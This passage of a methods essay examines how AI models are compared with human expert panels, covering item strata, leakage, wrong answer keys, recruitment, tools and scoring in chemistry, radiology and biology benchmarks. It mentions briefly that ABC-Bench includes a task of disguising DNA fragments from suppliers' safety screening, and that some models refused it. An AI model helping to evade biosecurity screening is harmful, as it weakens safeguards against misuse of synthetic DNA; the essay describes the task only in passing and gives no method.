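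The chemists' scores are distorted in the same way. Their mean of 48.2% comes from a mix of reactions that no working chemist encounters, and it would probably be higher on ordinary patent reactions. In principle, anyone with the panel's score in each group and that group's share of the full test set could reweight the results, but the outcome would be noisy. If one group made up half of the full test set, its ten items would determine half of the reweighted score, and a single answer would move that score by five points.

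### Familiar to the model or hard for a chemist

Template popularity measures how often a type of reaction appears in the model's training data, which may be quite different from how hard the reaction is for a chemist.

Jin and colleagues give an example of a template that is rare for an incidental reason. The reacting atoms sit next to both a carbonyl group and a phenyl ring. The software includes both neighbours in the template because either could affect a reaction. Few training reactions have the same combination. The phenyl ring makes no difference in this reaction, so a chemist would ignore it and see the reaction as more ordinary than the template's rarity suggests.

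Popularity also changes with the training data. In *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry*, Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one model on patent reactions up to different years and tested them all on Buchwald–Hartwig couplings, a reaction type first reported in 1994. The version trained on data up to 1996 had a single example in its training set and got 5.2% right. Versions with later cut-offs had far more examples and got over 60%. The same test reactions would fall in the rarest stratum for the 1996 version and in a much more popular one for the latest version, although the chemistry is identical and chemists today learn the reaction as a standard method.

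Bradshaw and colleagues separate two kinds of difficulty by training one model without any reactions from a given class and another with 1,000 of them. The errors of the model trained with these reactions show how hard the class is in itself, which they call intrinsic difficulty. The errors of the other model show how hard the class is to extrapolate to. Suzuki couplings of chlorides were easy to extrapolate to, with a drop of less than ten points, apparently because the training data still contained many other Suzuki couplings. Counting exact precedents would not have revealed this. Similarly, Coley and colleagues' model got more than 60% right even where the template had fewer than five precedents.

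Template popularity is still useful for studying where a model fails. It must also track human difficulty to some extent, because chemists know common reactions best. But a study that oversamples rare templates probably puts the model at a greater disadvantage than the panel, so its strata should be labeled "rare in the training data" instead of "hard". For a general-purpose language model, template popularity doesn't even show what is rare in the training data, because nobody outside the company can count that data.

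### Difficulty judged by other experts

Difficulty for people is best measured on people who take no other part in the study. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled independently, with the majority label as the recorded answer. They grouped the images by how many of the five had chosen that label, then scored several AI models and three other radiologists, whose readings were also in the dataset, on each group.

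For one of the findings, whether the image shows a support device such as a tube or a pacemaker, the accuracies were as follows.

| Backing for the majority label | Images | Three radiologists (mean) | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| All images | 500 | 93% | 72% | 72% |

The models look almost as good as radiologists on the contested images and are 26 points behind on the clear ones. The gap is smaller on contested images because radiologists' own accuracy falls when experts disagree. If a share p of experts backs the majority label, another expert with the same training should match it, and so be marked correct, with probability p. Across all findings, the three radiologists averaged 63% where p was 0.6 and 95% where it was 1. When p is 0.6, even an excellent radiologist can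 expect only about 60% on a yes-or-no question, while random guessing gets 50%. Such items barely distinguish an expert from a novice, and a test with many of them makes a weak model look expert.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results by level of expert agreement whenever the experts' scores are not high, which for yes-or-no tasks means below about 80%. The advice is good, but one of their examples is weaker than it looks. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 was only 0.02 behind the radiologists overall on F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. It was 0.35 behind on the images where all five radiologists agreed, but only about six of those 162 images showed an enlarged heart. The accuracy gap on those images was seven points, the same as on the images where four of the five agreed.

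The argument also applies differently to chemistry. On the X-rays, the recorded answer is a majority opinion, so disagreement among experts means that the answer is uncertain. In reaction prediction, the recorded answer comes from an experiment. Ten chemists may name ten different products for a reaction that gives the same product every time. Their disagreement shows that the item is hard, and hard items with reliable answers are worth keeping. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, warns in its guidance on diagnostic tests that leaving out difficult cases overstates performance, a problem it calls spectrum bias.

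### Why the panel cannot set its own strata

Sorting the items by the panel's own results is convenient because it needs no extra experts. An appendix figure in Jin and colleagues' paper groups the 80 reactions by the ten chemists' average accuracy, then compares the same chemists with the model in each group.

Luck affects both how the items are sorted and how the chemists score on them. If ten chemists and a model each have a 50% chance of getting any item right, then on about 17% of the items, three or fewer chemists will be right by chance. A researcher who labels these items "hard" will find that the chemists average 26% on them and the model 50%. On the items that at least seven chemists got right, the chemists average 74% and the model still gets 50%. The figure would show a model that beats people on hard questions and loses to them on easy ones, even though all the questions are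 equally hard and the model and chemists are equally good.

Real differences in difficulty between items make the effect smaller but never reverse it. A study can avoid the effect by using half of the panel's chemists to set the strata and only the other half in the comparison. Asking two or three outside chemists to rate each item in advance is cheaper, but their ratings will be cruder than actual results.

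Elangovan and colleagues had a similar problem with a second dataset, of about 200,000 mammograms. It had no readings by additional doctors, so they simulated one by picking at random from the labels used to determine the recorded answer. When those labels all agree, the simulated doctor always scores 100%. The X-ray comparison is much better evidence because the three radiologists could have been wrong.

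### Items chosen because someone failed them

Test builders sometimes keep an item only if current models get it wrong. This keeps the benchmark useful for longer, but it biases comparisons with people. The remaining items are ones those models got wrong by chance or because of a systematic weakness. A new model built in a similar way will share many of those weaknesses, so the filter lowers its score much more than the human panel's, and this accounts for part of any human lead on the test.

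Filtering for items a model misses also concentrates mistakes in the recorded answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have a wrong recorded answer. A model that gets 90% of the other 950 right misses 95 of them, along with nearly all of the 50. If the builder keeps only the misses, about a third of the new test's items (50 of 145) have wrong recorded answers. A chemist who answered every item correctly would score 95% on the original test but only about 66% on the new one.

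Keeping only items that non-experts fail removes questions that anyone could answer by common sense or a quick search, which is useful if the claim is about expertise. It also guarantees a gap between experts and non-experts, so the size of that gap is no longer a finding. The filter favours the humans if the builder also requires that some expert got each item right, as ARC Prize in effect required of ordinary players for its puzzle games.

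Filtering items by difficulty does less harm if the test builder keeps the rejected items as a separate stratum. The test can then contain mostly hard items, and reweighting the strata recovers the score for the whole population of items. The comparison should exclude the models or people who did the filtering.

### Leakage and splits by date

*Leakage* means that the training data contain the test items or very similar ones. A chemist on the panel has normally not read the patents that the items come from, but the model may have trained on other reactions from those patents.

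Most reaction benchmarks allow this, because their makers assign individual reactions to the training or test set at random. One patent often lists dozens of similar reactions, such as one transformation applied to a series of starting materials, and a random split puts some in each set. Bradshaw and colleagues measured the effect with a model much like the Molecular Transformer, keeping the amount of training data constant. The model scored 65% with a random split, 58% when they kept each document's reactions in the same set, and 55% when they kept each author's reactions in the same set.

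How much leakage a split removes depends on which reactions it keeps together. In the tests by Sabanza Gil and colleagues, the Molecular Transformer scored 72.6% on randomly chosen reactions and 71.9% on reactions whose products were absent from the training data. Keeping all reactions with the same product on one side of the split therefore removes little of the leakage, presumably because a patent's other products are nearly the same molecule.

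A drop of ten points is about as large as the Molecular Transformer's eleven-point lead over the best chemist in the 2018 comparison. The 80 reactions in that comparison came from a standard benchmark with a random split. Bradshaw and colleagues used different data and an ordinary mix of reactions, so their ten points can't be subtracted from the lead, but nobody knows how much of it would remain on patents left out of the model's training data.

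Other fields show the same pattern. *Refnd* (2026) reports that a random split of biological sequences left 1,494 test sequences closely related to a training sequence and only 231 that were not. A neural network's clear lead over a simple linear model disappeared once a stricter split put different sequence families in the training and test sets. Leakage can therefore change the ranking of models as well as their scores. A useful check for any baseline is to find each test item's nearest relative in the training data and report accuracy by how close that relative is.

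A split by date is stricter in another way, because every test item is newer than everything in the training data. Bradshaw and colleagues found that accuracy began to fall after the training cut-off and kept falling as the gap grew, although a model trained on reactions up to 1996 still correctly predicted some from nearly 25 years later. For a commercial language model with undisclosed training data, recent or unpublished items are usually the only protection against leakage. The model must also have no web access during the test, or it could look up answers published after its training cut-off.

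A single cut-off date may be unrepresentative. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes models that predict which lines of a program will soon be deleted. It measures them by concordance, the share of pairs of lines that a model puts in the right order, where guessing gets 0.5. Concordance was 0.83 when lines were split by file, 0.75 when lines added in the same batch were kept together, and 0.72 when the model had to predict forward in time. Across five cut-off dates, the forward score ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, so a single date could have made the model look useful or barely better than guessing. The paper recommends using several dates and reporting the spread.

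Splitting by date also changes what the test measures, because newer reactions include newer chemistry, which some panel members may know from recent reading or their own work. Each expert should therefore mark any item they recognise, and the analysis should leave out their answer to it.

### How long the test can be

A longer test gives more precise scores, but experts tire. At three minutes per reaction, 80 items take four hours. Halving the contribution of luck to the top chemist's score would take 320 items, or sixteen hours. Some experts don't finish even a short test, as the incomplete answers in the solubility survey show.

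Fatigue lowers the experts' scores but not the model's. If the items run from common to rare reactions, the chemists are most tired when they reach the rarest ones, and the panel looks worse on rare chemistry than it is. Each expert should therefore get the items in a different random order. The organisers can then compare accuracy early and late in the session, and a clear decline means the test was too long. Short sessions on separate days also help, as long as nobody looks up the answers in between.

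A larger test can also be divided among the experts. With 160 items, each chemist might answer 40, with the same number from every stratum, while the model answers all 160. This design suits a claim about the experts' mean score but is poorly suited to finding the best chemist, since one person may have drawn an easier set.

### Wrong records and the ceiling they set

If 8 of the 80 recorded answers are wrong, a chemist who answers every item correctly will match only the other 72 and score 90%. A model that scores 88% may therefore have almost no room to improve.

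More generally, let e be the share of items with a wrong recorded answer, a the accuracy on the sound items, and m the share of the wrong records that the predictor happens to reproduce. Then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-e)\,a + e\,m$$

The perfect chemist has a = 1 and m = 0. If m is zero for both sides, wrong records shrink the gap between them but cannot reverse it. With e at 10%, a true gap of 20 points is measured as 18 points.

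The comparison becomes unfair when m differs. Suppose that a chemist and a model each get 54 of the 72 sound items right. The chemist scores 54 out of 80, or 67.5%. If the model also reproduces four of the eight wrong records, it scores 58 out of 80, or 72.5%, and leads by five points only because it matched those errors.

A model can do this only when the mistakes follow a pattern, because it can't predict random slips by the software that extracted the reaction. Coley and colleagues note that the patent data often leave out catalysts that the chemists used. In one of their examples, a Suzuki coupling, the model predicts the right product without relying on the palladium catalyst, apparently because so many training examples lack one. A chemist new to the dataset could lose the point, as Kimi K3 did when the oxidising agent was missing. The recorded product is correct in these cases, but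 the incomplete question affects the scores in the same way as a wrong recorded answer. The instructions to the panel should say that catalysts and reagents may be missing, ideally with a few worked examples from the training data.

Image recognition provides direct evidence that models learn a dataset's mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) ranked 34 image classifiers on mislabeled pictures, once using the original labels and once using corrected ones. The two rankings were negatively correlated, so the models that best matched the wrong labels tended to do worse on the right ones.

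Errors in the answer key can also hide a model's failures. When people expect a few percent of the recorded answers to be wrong, a model's last few percent of mistakes look like errors in the key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguities. Leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school word problems, and errors in the key could no longer explain those failures.

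For numerical answers, measurement error plays the part of the wrong record. If the laboratory's errors are independent of the predictor's, their squares add:

$$\text{measured error}^2 = \text{predictor's error}^2 + \text{laboratory's error}^2$$

Allowing for a laboratory error of 0.6 log units would reduce the pooled errors in the solubility survey from 1.087 to about 0.91 for the experts and from 1.140 to about 0.97 for the algorithms. Both groups' predictions were therefore closer to the true solubilities than their scores suggest.

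Wrong records are probably most common among rare reactions. An error such as a missing atom gives a reaction a pattern that no other reaction shares, which puts it in the rarest stratum. Schwaller and colleagues suspected this when they tested their model on 15,418 reactions from 2017. It got 87.6% right where classification software recognised the type of reaction and 46.3% where it did not, and they remark that many wrongly transcribed reactions end up in the second group. Unusual reactions that were recorded correctly end up there too, so bad records explain only part of the difference. Still, equal allocation is likely to lower the ceiling. If 2% of common records and 20% of rare ones are wrong, then 3.8% of records are wrong in the natural mix from the opening example, compared with 11% in the equal mix.

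### The Molecular Transformer's misses

For ten of the 80 reactions, the first answer from Schwaller and colleagues' model did not match the recorded product. For six of these, its second answer did not match either. Schwaller and colleagues comment on five of those six.

In one case the recorded product lacks a carbon atom that it must contain. In another the model predicted the correct product, but the recorded answer also includes a doubtful by-product. In a third, the recorded product could form only with a source of hydroxide, which is missing from the input. A perfect chemist would probably be marked wrong on the first two items and perhaps the third, so the highest achievable score on this test is at most about 97.5%.

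The other two cases are less clear. In one, either of two amines could react, and the model predicted that the less crowded one would. In the other, the model predicted that an alcohol group would react, while the record implies that an ester broke up first. Schwaller and colleagues argue that the model's answers are chemically reasonable. They may be, but a reasonable prediction isn't evidence that the record is wrong. Experiments regularly surprise chemists, and a prediction test is partly meant to measure whether a model can predict those surprising outcomes.

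Giving the model credit for the first three cases would raise its score from 87.5% to 91.25%. Schwaller and colleagues rightly did not do this. They had examined only items that the model missed, so corrections could only raise its score. They did not review the best chemist's 19 or so misses in the same way.

### An audit that favours neither side

Medical statisticians call this mistake *discrepant resolution*. A laboratory compares a new diagnostic test with an older one, re-examines only the patients on whom the two disagree, and corrects the older test's results. In the FDA's example, the tests disagree on 9 of 220 patients, and the correction raises their agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. Agreement can only go up, even if the laboratory settles the nine cases by coin flip, because it never re-examines the cases in which both tests gave the same wrong result.

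Re-testing only the disagreements can turn a good result into a perfect one. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* reports that a new test for another bacterium, *Chlamydophila pneumoniae*, correctly identified 91% of positive samples and 96% of negative ones. After the researchers re-tested the disagreements, both figures rose to 100%. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports a better way to handle disagreements. A third test agreed with the new system in 55 of 86 disagreements and with the older method in the other 31. The researchers published these numbers but changed no results, because they had used the third test only on disagreements and it could itself be wrong.

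The following rule applies the same reasoning to a human baseline:

- Two chemists who are not on the panel check every item before anyone answers it. They see neither the model's predictions nor any expert's.
- They reject or repair a record only on documentary grounds, such as a mismatch with the text of the patent, atoms that do not add up, or a necessary reagent that the patent mentions and the dataset omits. "I would have expected a different product" is not a ground. It would remove the reactions that surprise chemists and so raise the panel's score.
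- Software may flag suspicious records if it checks a fixed rule, such as the count of atoms. A reaction-prediction model may not, because it would flag the records that models get wrong.
- The report gives the number of rejected and repaired items in each stratum. A high number in the rare strata means that the test describes only the well-documented part of rare chemistry.

If an error comes to light after the answers are in, the auditors should check all the items, including those that the model and the experts both got right. If there are too many to check, they should check a random sample from each stratum and use it to estimate the error rate, without correcting individual scores. Any correction applies to every expert and to the model, and the original scores appear next to the corrected ones.

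A full audit takes a lot of expert time. If two auditors each need 15 minutes per reaction to find and read the patent, 80 reactions take them 40 hours in total, as much as ten chemists spend answering the same 80 questions.

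## Recruiting experts and matching their conditions to the model's

The choice of participants can change the human score as much as the choice of questions. In the 2017 reaction study, the ten participants averaged 48.2%. The eight with a background in organic chemistry averaged 55.0%, and the two chemical engineering students averaged 20.7%. The model scored 69.1%, so its lead over the chemists was 21 points with the two students included and 14 without them.

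Readers can make this calculation because Jin and colleagues published every individual score and described each group's training. Other studies report less. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that researchers have no agreed standard for testing the people they compare with machine learning algorithms, and note that some papers may not even report how many people took part or how expert they were.

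Even in the 2017 paper, the makeup of the panel is unclear. The main text includes professors among the eight organic chemists, but the appendix mentions only graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The acknowledgements thank members of two MIT departments for taking part, so the panel probably represents chemists at MIT better than chemists in general.

### Who counts as an expert

A degree is the easiest qualification to check, but it is weak evidence of skill at a particular task. Years of experience are better evidence if the person spent them using that skill. A chemistry professor who has supervised others for two decades may not have worked out a reaction on paper for years, while a doctoral student may do it every day. Recruits are therefore worth asking how often they have used the skill in the past few months. Organisers also need to know how close each person's specialty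 is to the test items.

Careful entry requirements do not guarantee a capable panel, as *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) shows. This test of laboratory biology gave AI agents and human biologists three tasks: designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, disguising fragments from DNA suppliers' safety screening, and programming a liquid-handling robot. The biologists needed a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning, and at least two years of Python programming. The organisers checked their CVs.

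On a scale from 0 to 1, these experts averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 on the three tasks, and every model tested beat the median expert on every task for which it had a score. Scores for designing fragments, which averaged 0.33, were sharply split. The paper gives each model's percentile among the twelve experts who did this task. Together with the average and its standard error, these percentiles imply that one expert scored 1.0, four about 0.75 and seven roughly zero.

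The median expert scored almost zero, so a model could beat that score with any partial credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.70, more than twice the experts' mean, yet five of the twelve experts did better. The experts' mean mostly measures how many of the biologists could produce a working answer in code. A short qualifying exercise would probably have identified many of those who couldn't, before anyone paid them for a five-hour task.

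Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no consensus" on who counts as an expert and that other groups would score differently. They say their result suggests that models can match or exceed many members of a group expected to do well, which is about as much as the data support.

### The expert's own field

An expert's score can depend more on the subject of the questions than on who the expert is. *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case. Its benchmark has 1,180 multiple-choice questions drawn from 383 chemistry papers. Each question shows a molecule or reaction, describes an observed effect such as resistance to oxidation, and asks which of four visible structural features best explains it. The task is explanation rather than prediction, but recruiting experts for it raises the same problems.

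Five faculty members and three doctoral or postdoctoral researchers answered the same 600 questions. Their scores averaged 73.3% and ranged from 68.3% to 80.0%. One faculty member, who had more than 15 years' experience in organic and medicinal chemistry, also marked which questions fell outside his main research area.

| Questions | Number | This expert | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In his field | 340 | 94.1% | 70.6% |
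| Outside his field | 260 | 42.3% | 84.6% |
| All | 600 | 71.7% | 76.7% |

His accuracy fell by 52 points outside his field, whereas the best and worst members of the panel were only 12 points apart. The mix of questions therefore determined whether he or the model scored higher. If a share w of the questions is in his field, his expected score is 94.1w + 42.3(1 − w), and the model's is 70.6w + 84.6(1 − w). These scores are equal when w is 0.64. The actual share was 0.57, and the model won by five points. Replacing about 46 of the questions outside his field with questions in it would have produced a tie.

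Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 owes its overall score to breadth and has not caught up with experts at judging which feature matters most. That may be right, but the breakdown covers only one chemist, who defined his own field. If he tended to mark questions as outside his field when he found them difficult, the 52-point gap is inflated. The model did better on the questions outside his field, so they were not harder in general. A cleaner method is to have experts list their fields before the test and have someone else sort the items.

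The models' headline scores cover all 1,180 questions, so they are not comparable with the experts' 73.3%, which comes from a subset of 600 with a different mix. Half of those 600 questions concern single molecules, compared with 29% of the full set. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on the full set, at 78.6%. On the experts' 600 questions, it scored 76.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.5%, both above the average expert and below the best one. Chen and colleagues present the human scores as a guide to how hard the questions are, not as a direct comparison with the models.

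When the experts' answers were pooled, the most popular choice matched the recorded answer on 99.7% of the questions, far above the accuracy of any individual or model. The range of specialties probably helped. If eight experts with the panel's average accuracy made mistakes independently, at least five would be right on about 86% of the questions. At least five were right on 94%, which suggests that most questions fell within the knowledge of several panel members.

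### Matching items to specialties

One way to deal with specialization is to give each expert only questions from their own area. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and colleagues, 2025), a set of difficult questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, did this. According to Liu and colleagues, models outperformed the experts on it. This is more impressive than beating the same virologists on questions from across the field, because unfamiliar topics can't explain the experts' lower scores.

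With matched items, each expert answers a different test, so the model's overall score is the wrong figure to compare with the experts' average. The model should be scored separately on each expert's items. Let Sⱼ be the set of items given to expert j, let xᵢⱼ be 1 if that expert gets item i right and 0 otherwise, and let mᵢ be the same for the model. The experts' average lead over the model is then

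$$D = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{i \in S_j}(x_{ij}-m_i)$$

For the chemist in the table, the inner average is +23.5 points on the items in his field and −5.0 points on all 600.

Matching makes each expert's score less precise. A chemist who answers all 80 reactions has a standard error of at most 5.6 points, but one who answers only the 20 in their field may have one of 11. Matching also narrows the claim. A matched panel is the right comparison for a model that would replace a specialist, while an unmatched panel suits a tool for chemists who have to work outside their specialty, where such a tool is probably most useful.

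### Subgroups and exclusions

Researchers should define the groups of experts before the test and report each group's size and score. They can also report an overall average. Readers should be cautious about scores from small groups. The two chemical engineering students in 2017 clearly found the test much harder than the others did, but two people are too few to estimate how chemical engineers do in general.

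Exclusions need fixed rules because they can easily change the result. Suppose a researcher finds the model's 21-point lead in 2017 implausibly large. Dropping the two students reduces it to 14 points. If the researcher also drops the two organic chemists who scored 40.0%, on the theory that they weren't trying, the lead falls to 9 points.

The study plan should list the permitted grounds for exclusion. Reasonable grounds are failing the entry requirements, failing a qualifying test made of other items, leaving more than a stated share of the test unanswered, and using forbidden help. A low score should never be grounds for exclusion. In the solubility survey, the organisers sensibly excluded the participant who gave five decimal places, but they made that decision after they had the answers.

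A neutral rule for excluding attempts can still favour one side. Liu and colleagues left out two incomplete human submissions. People who abandon a task have often found it hard, so leaving them out tends to raise the human average. The study also left out runs in which a model refused the task, and three Claude models refused more than half of the fragment-design runs. A model that refuses most requests may still have the ability, but users would get little benefit from it. The simplest solution is to report scores with and without the exclusions.

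The report should also state how many people declined the invitation. Fewer than one in ten of those invited to the solubility survey replied, and chemists who volunteer for a solubility test may be better at it than most chemists, or may enjoy puzzles more.

### Information about the question

Small differences in the information given to the experts and the model can reveal part of the answer to one side. When Coley and colleagues tested their model on 40,000 reactions, its input identified the molecules that would contribute no atoms other than hydrogen to the product. This is an advantage because methanol, for instance, may be only the solvent, or it may react and become part of the product. A chemist has to work out which, but someone who labels the molecules after seeing the recorded product already knows.

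The paper's supplement shows that the chemists had no such help. Coley and colleagues gave them drawings of the starting molecules and asked them to draw the expected major product. The researchers also withheld the labels from the model for these 80 reactions "to make it a fair comparison", so the chemists and the model both had to predict which molecules would react.

The missing labels and the larger share of rare chemistry may therefore each account for part of the model's 13-point drop between the full test set and the 80 reactions. The published scores can't separate the two causes.

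One remaining difference is that the model has to change at least one bond, so it can't answer "no reaction". Nearly every record in the patent data describes a reaction that worked, so this restriction rules out an answer that is almost always wrong. A chemist might well give that answer when a necessary reagent seems to be missing, so the instructions should tell the panel that every item has a new product.

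### Tools, time and attempts

A panel's score also depends on which tools the experts can use. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) conclude that their language model ether0, trained to solve chemistry problems, outperforms human experts at designing molecules. The human score is the average for four people: two with PhDs in organic chemistry, one with a PhD in chemical engineering and one doctoral candidate in organic chemistry. Each received 200 questions. They could use ChemDraw, a program for drawing molecules, but not the internet or PubChem, a public database of chemical compounds.

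These four experts flagged the tasks they considered impossible without other tools, and Narayanan and colleagues left those tasks out of the analysis. This kept some near-certain zeros out of the human scores. It also removed the tasks on which a chemist's usual tools would have made the most difference, so the study can't show how the model compares with a chemist at work.

Tools that help people answer are hard to distinguish from tools that answer for them. For example, ChemDraw can turn a systematic chemical name into a structure, which is one of the tasks in ether0's benchmark. A study should therefore list the features experts may use as well as the programs.

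The time limit should be long enough that it doesn't affect the experts' scores. Giving experts the same time as the model makes little sense, because Coley and colleagues' model takes about a quarter of a second per reaction, and no chemist could compete at that speed. Coley and colleagues set no explicit limit. Liu and colleagues allowed five hours per task, and their experts spent 175 hours on 34 scored submissions and two incomplete ones, an average of nearly five hours each. The limit probably stopped some of them from finishing or checking their work. Recording the time spent on each item lets organisers see whether people who ran out of time did worse.

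The number of attempts is easier to equalise, but studies often don't. ChemExplain used the majority answer from three runs of each model, while each expert answered once. If a model's runs were independent and each had a 75% chance of being right, the majority answer would be right at least 84% of the time. Real runs tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually much smaller. But GPT-5.4 led the average expert by only 3.4 points, so even a small gain could matter. The fairest comparison with an expert's single answer is the model's average accuracy over several separate runs.

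### Answer format and practice

An unfamiliar format can lower experts' scores for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested, as with the missing minus signs in the solubility survey. Chemists rarely read or write SMILES by hand, so it was important that the experts in the ether0 study could use software to display it as drawings. Letting experts draw their answers and converting the drawings automatically avoids most of this problem.

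Psychologists call such extra requirements auxiliary task demands. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that these demands can hide a model's abilities, and the same is true of people. Liu and colleagues corrected simple syntax errors, such as wrong indentation, before scoring the biologists' programs, but they did not correct errors in logic. A biologist who understood the DNA could therefore still lose most of the points because of a programming mistake.

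Models usually get far more practice than people do. A reaction model may train on 400,000 examples from the same dataset as the test, while the chemists see their first example when the test begins. In some of ether0's tasks, the grading software rejects any molecule containing a ring or small fragment that is not in its reference collection. The model trained on problems graded by this rule, but a chemist who had never heard of it could propose a sensible molecule and get no credit.

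A practice set of ten or twenty items with their recorded answers would teach the panel most of these conventions. Organisers should pay experts for this time, as Jaffe and Sherburn did for preparation in their study of AI research. Liu and colleagues suspect that early feedback would have improved their experts' later work, for instance by persuading them to spend more time checking. After hundreds of practice examples, however, the panel represents chemists trained on this dataset rather than chemists in general. That may be the right comparison for a model trained on the same dataset, but it is a poor guide to how an ordinary chemist would do.

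### Pay and AI assistance

Liu and colleagues paid $200 for each task finished with "reasonable effort", or roughly $40 an hour at the average time spent. Experts in the ether0 study received $10 per question. Paying by the question rewards speed, since at that rate someone who takes five minutes per question earns $120 an hour and someone who takes twenty earns $30. A fixed fee with a bonus for accuracy gives people a reason to check their answers. The report should state the payment terms.

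Experts who secretly use AI pull the human score towards the model's. If a panel with a true accuracy of 50% copies a fifth of its answers from a model that gets 80% right, it will score 56%. Liu and colleagues told participants not to use AI and checked by using the screenshots that Upwork, a freelancing platform, takes during paid work and by comparing the submissions with model-generated answers.

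Neither screenshots nor comparing answers can reliably detect whether experts used a model for reaction prediction. Screenshots don't show a phone on the desk. Comparing answers works for long programs because two people seldom write the same one, but a chemist and a model that both predict a reaction correctly will name the same molecule. Only shared mistakes, especially strange ones, suggest that an expert used a model, and a test of 80 items may contain few of them. A supervised session in a room without phones is the surest safeguard, but it limits the panel to people who can travel.

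### Identical or normal working conditions

Researchers disagree about whether experts should work under the same conditions as the model or under their usual working conditions. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, favour giving people and AI systems the same instructions, examples, answer format and access to tools. If only one side can search the web, a difference in scores may reflect the search engine rather than the ability being tested. Identical conditions are also easier for another group to reproduce.

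The objection is that the same conditions can burden one side more than the other. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies cognitive science's distinction between competence and performance to this problem. Competence is the knowledge underlying an ability, and performance is what someone or something does on a particular occasion (*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, 2024). A gap in performance may come from how the test was run and need not reflect a gap in competence.

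ABC-Bench required both experts and AI agents to solve the tasks by writing code, which suits a language model. Liu and colleagues point out that a biologist would more naturally design DNA fragments with a dedicated program or by hand. They recommend letting experts use their normal tools and methods, even when these differ from what the AI agents have. Results from a panel that works this way show what an employer would get from an expert.

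Normal working conditions also cause problems. The answers to most benchmark questions are already published, so a chemist with access to a reaction database could look up the patent behind an item, and the test would then measure searching. Many chemists now also use language models in their normal work, so the "human" baseline would measure people and AI together.

Researchers also risk excusing every low human score by imagining what the experts could have done with better tools or more motivation. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of human competence. It adds that researchers have been far more sceptical about AI systems' performance than about how the human comparison was chosen and scored. Liu and colleagues may be right that their biologists would do better with familiar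 software, but until someone tests this, it can't count against the models.

Test conditions should depend on the claim. A claim about ability, such as "the model predicts products more accurately than chemists do from the same information", requires identical information and no outside help for either side. The answer format can still differ, since a chemist's drawing and a model's SMILES string can represent the same molecule. A claim about replacing experts at work requires normal working conditions, including the databases chemists usually use. The model should then have the tools it would have in use, as Burnell and colleagues recommend for AI systems generally.

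A study can also measure expert performance both with and without tools. Half of the panel answers items 1 to 40 without tools and items 41 to 80 with their usual software and reference works, and the other half uses tools only for items 1 to 40. Nobody sees an item twice, and the difference between each expert's two scores estimates how much the tools help. The items must be unpublished, or the experts could look up the answers. With ten experts, the average difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so this design would probably detect a ten-point benefit from tools but could easily miss a five-point one.

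## Scoring exact answers and near misses

*Strict scoring* gives credit only for an answer identical to the recorded one. *Relaxed scoring* also gives full or partial credit for a close answer, by a stated rule. Suppose chemists often recognise a reaction but attach a group one atom away from the right place, while the model is either exactly right or far off. Relaxed scoring will then raise the chemists' scores much more than the model's.

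### When two structures count as the same molecule

Strict scoring of molecules requires several decisions, including how to turn chemists' drawings into text. Coley and colleagues required their model's SMILES to match the recorded one exactly, so a prediction with a stray charge would be marked wrong. A person comparing drawings by eye may overlook the same mistake. Converting the drawings automatically avoids this, as long as the chemists confirm the structure that the program displays.

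Canonical SMILES removes differences in spelling. It doesn't settle what to do about salts, charges, tautomers and stereochemistry.

Many products are salts, such as an amine combined with hydrochloric acid, and SMILES writes these as separate pieces with a dot between them. Coley and colleagues found more than one piece in the recorded product for 3.4% of their 40,000 test reactions. Their model scored 86.4% on the other reactions and 85.6% on all of them, which implies about 63% on the reactions with multi-piece products. Some of those misses may have had the main molecule right and another piece wrong, and a rule that compares only the largest piece would accept them. The same rule would have marked the Molecular Transformer correct on the reaction whose record includes a doubtful by-product, raising its score on the 80 reactions from 87.5% to 88.75%. It might have raised the chemists'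 scores too, because a chemist who has to name the major product will normally draw one molecule.

Charges raise a similar problem. A carboxylic acid that loses a hydrogen ion becomes a negatively charged carboxylate, and the form a chemist isolates depends on how acidic the mixture is at the end. Few chemists would call drawing one instead of the other a serious mistake. But in one of Coley and colleagues' test reactions, the only recorded change is that a carboxylate is neutralised. If the two forms count as equal, the recorded product is the same as a starting material and the right answer becomes "no reaction". Organisers should remove such items before anyone answers them. Software can find them by checking whether the recorded product, after all the conversions, matches one of the reactants.

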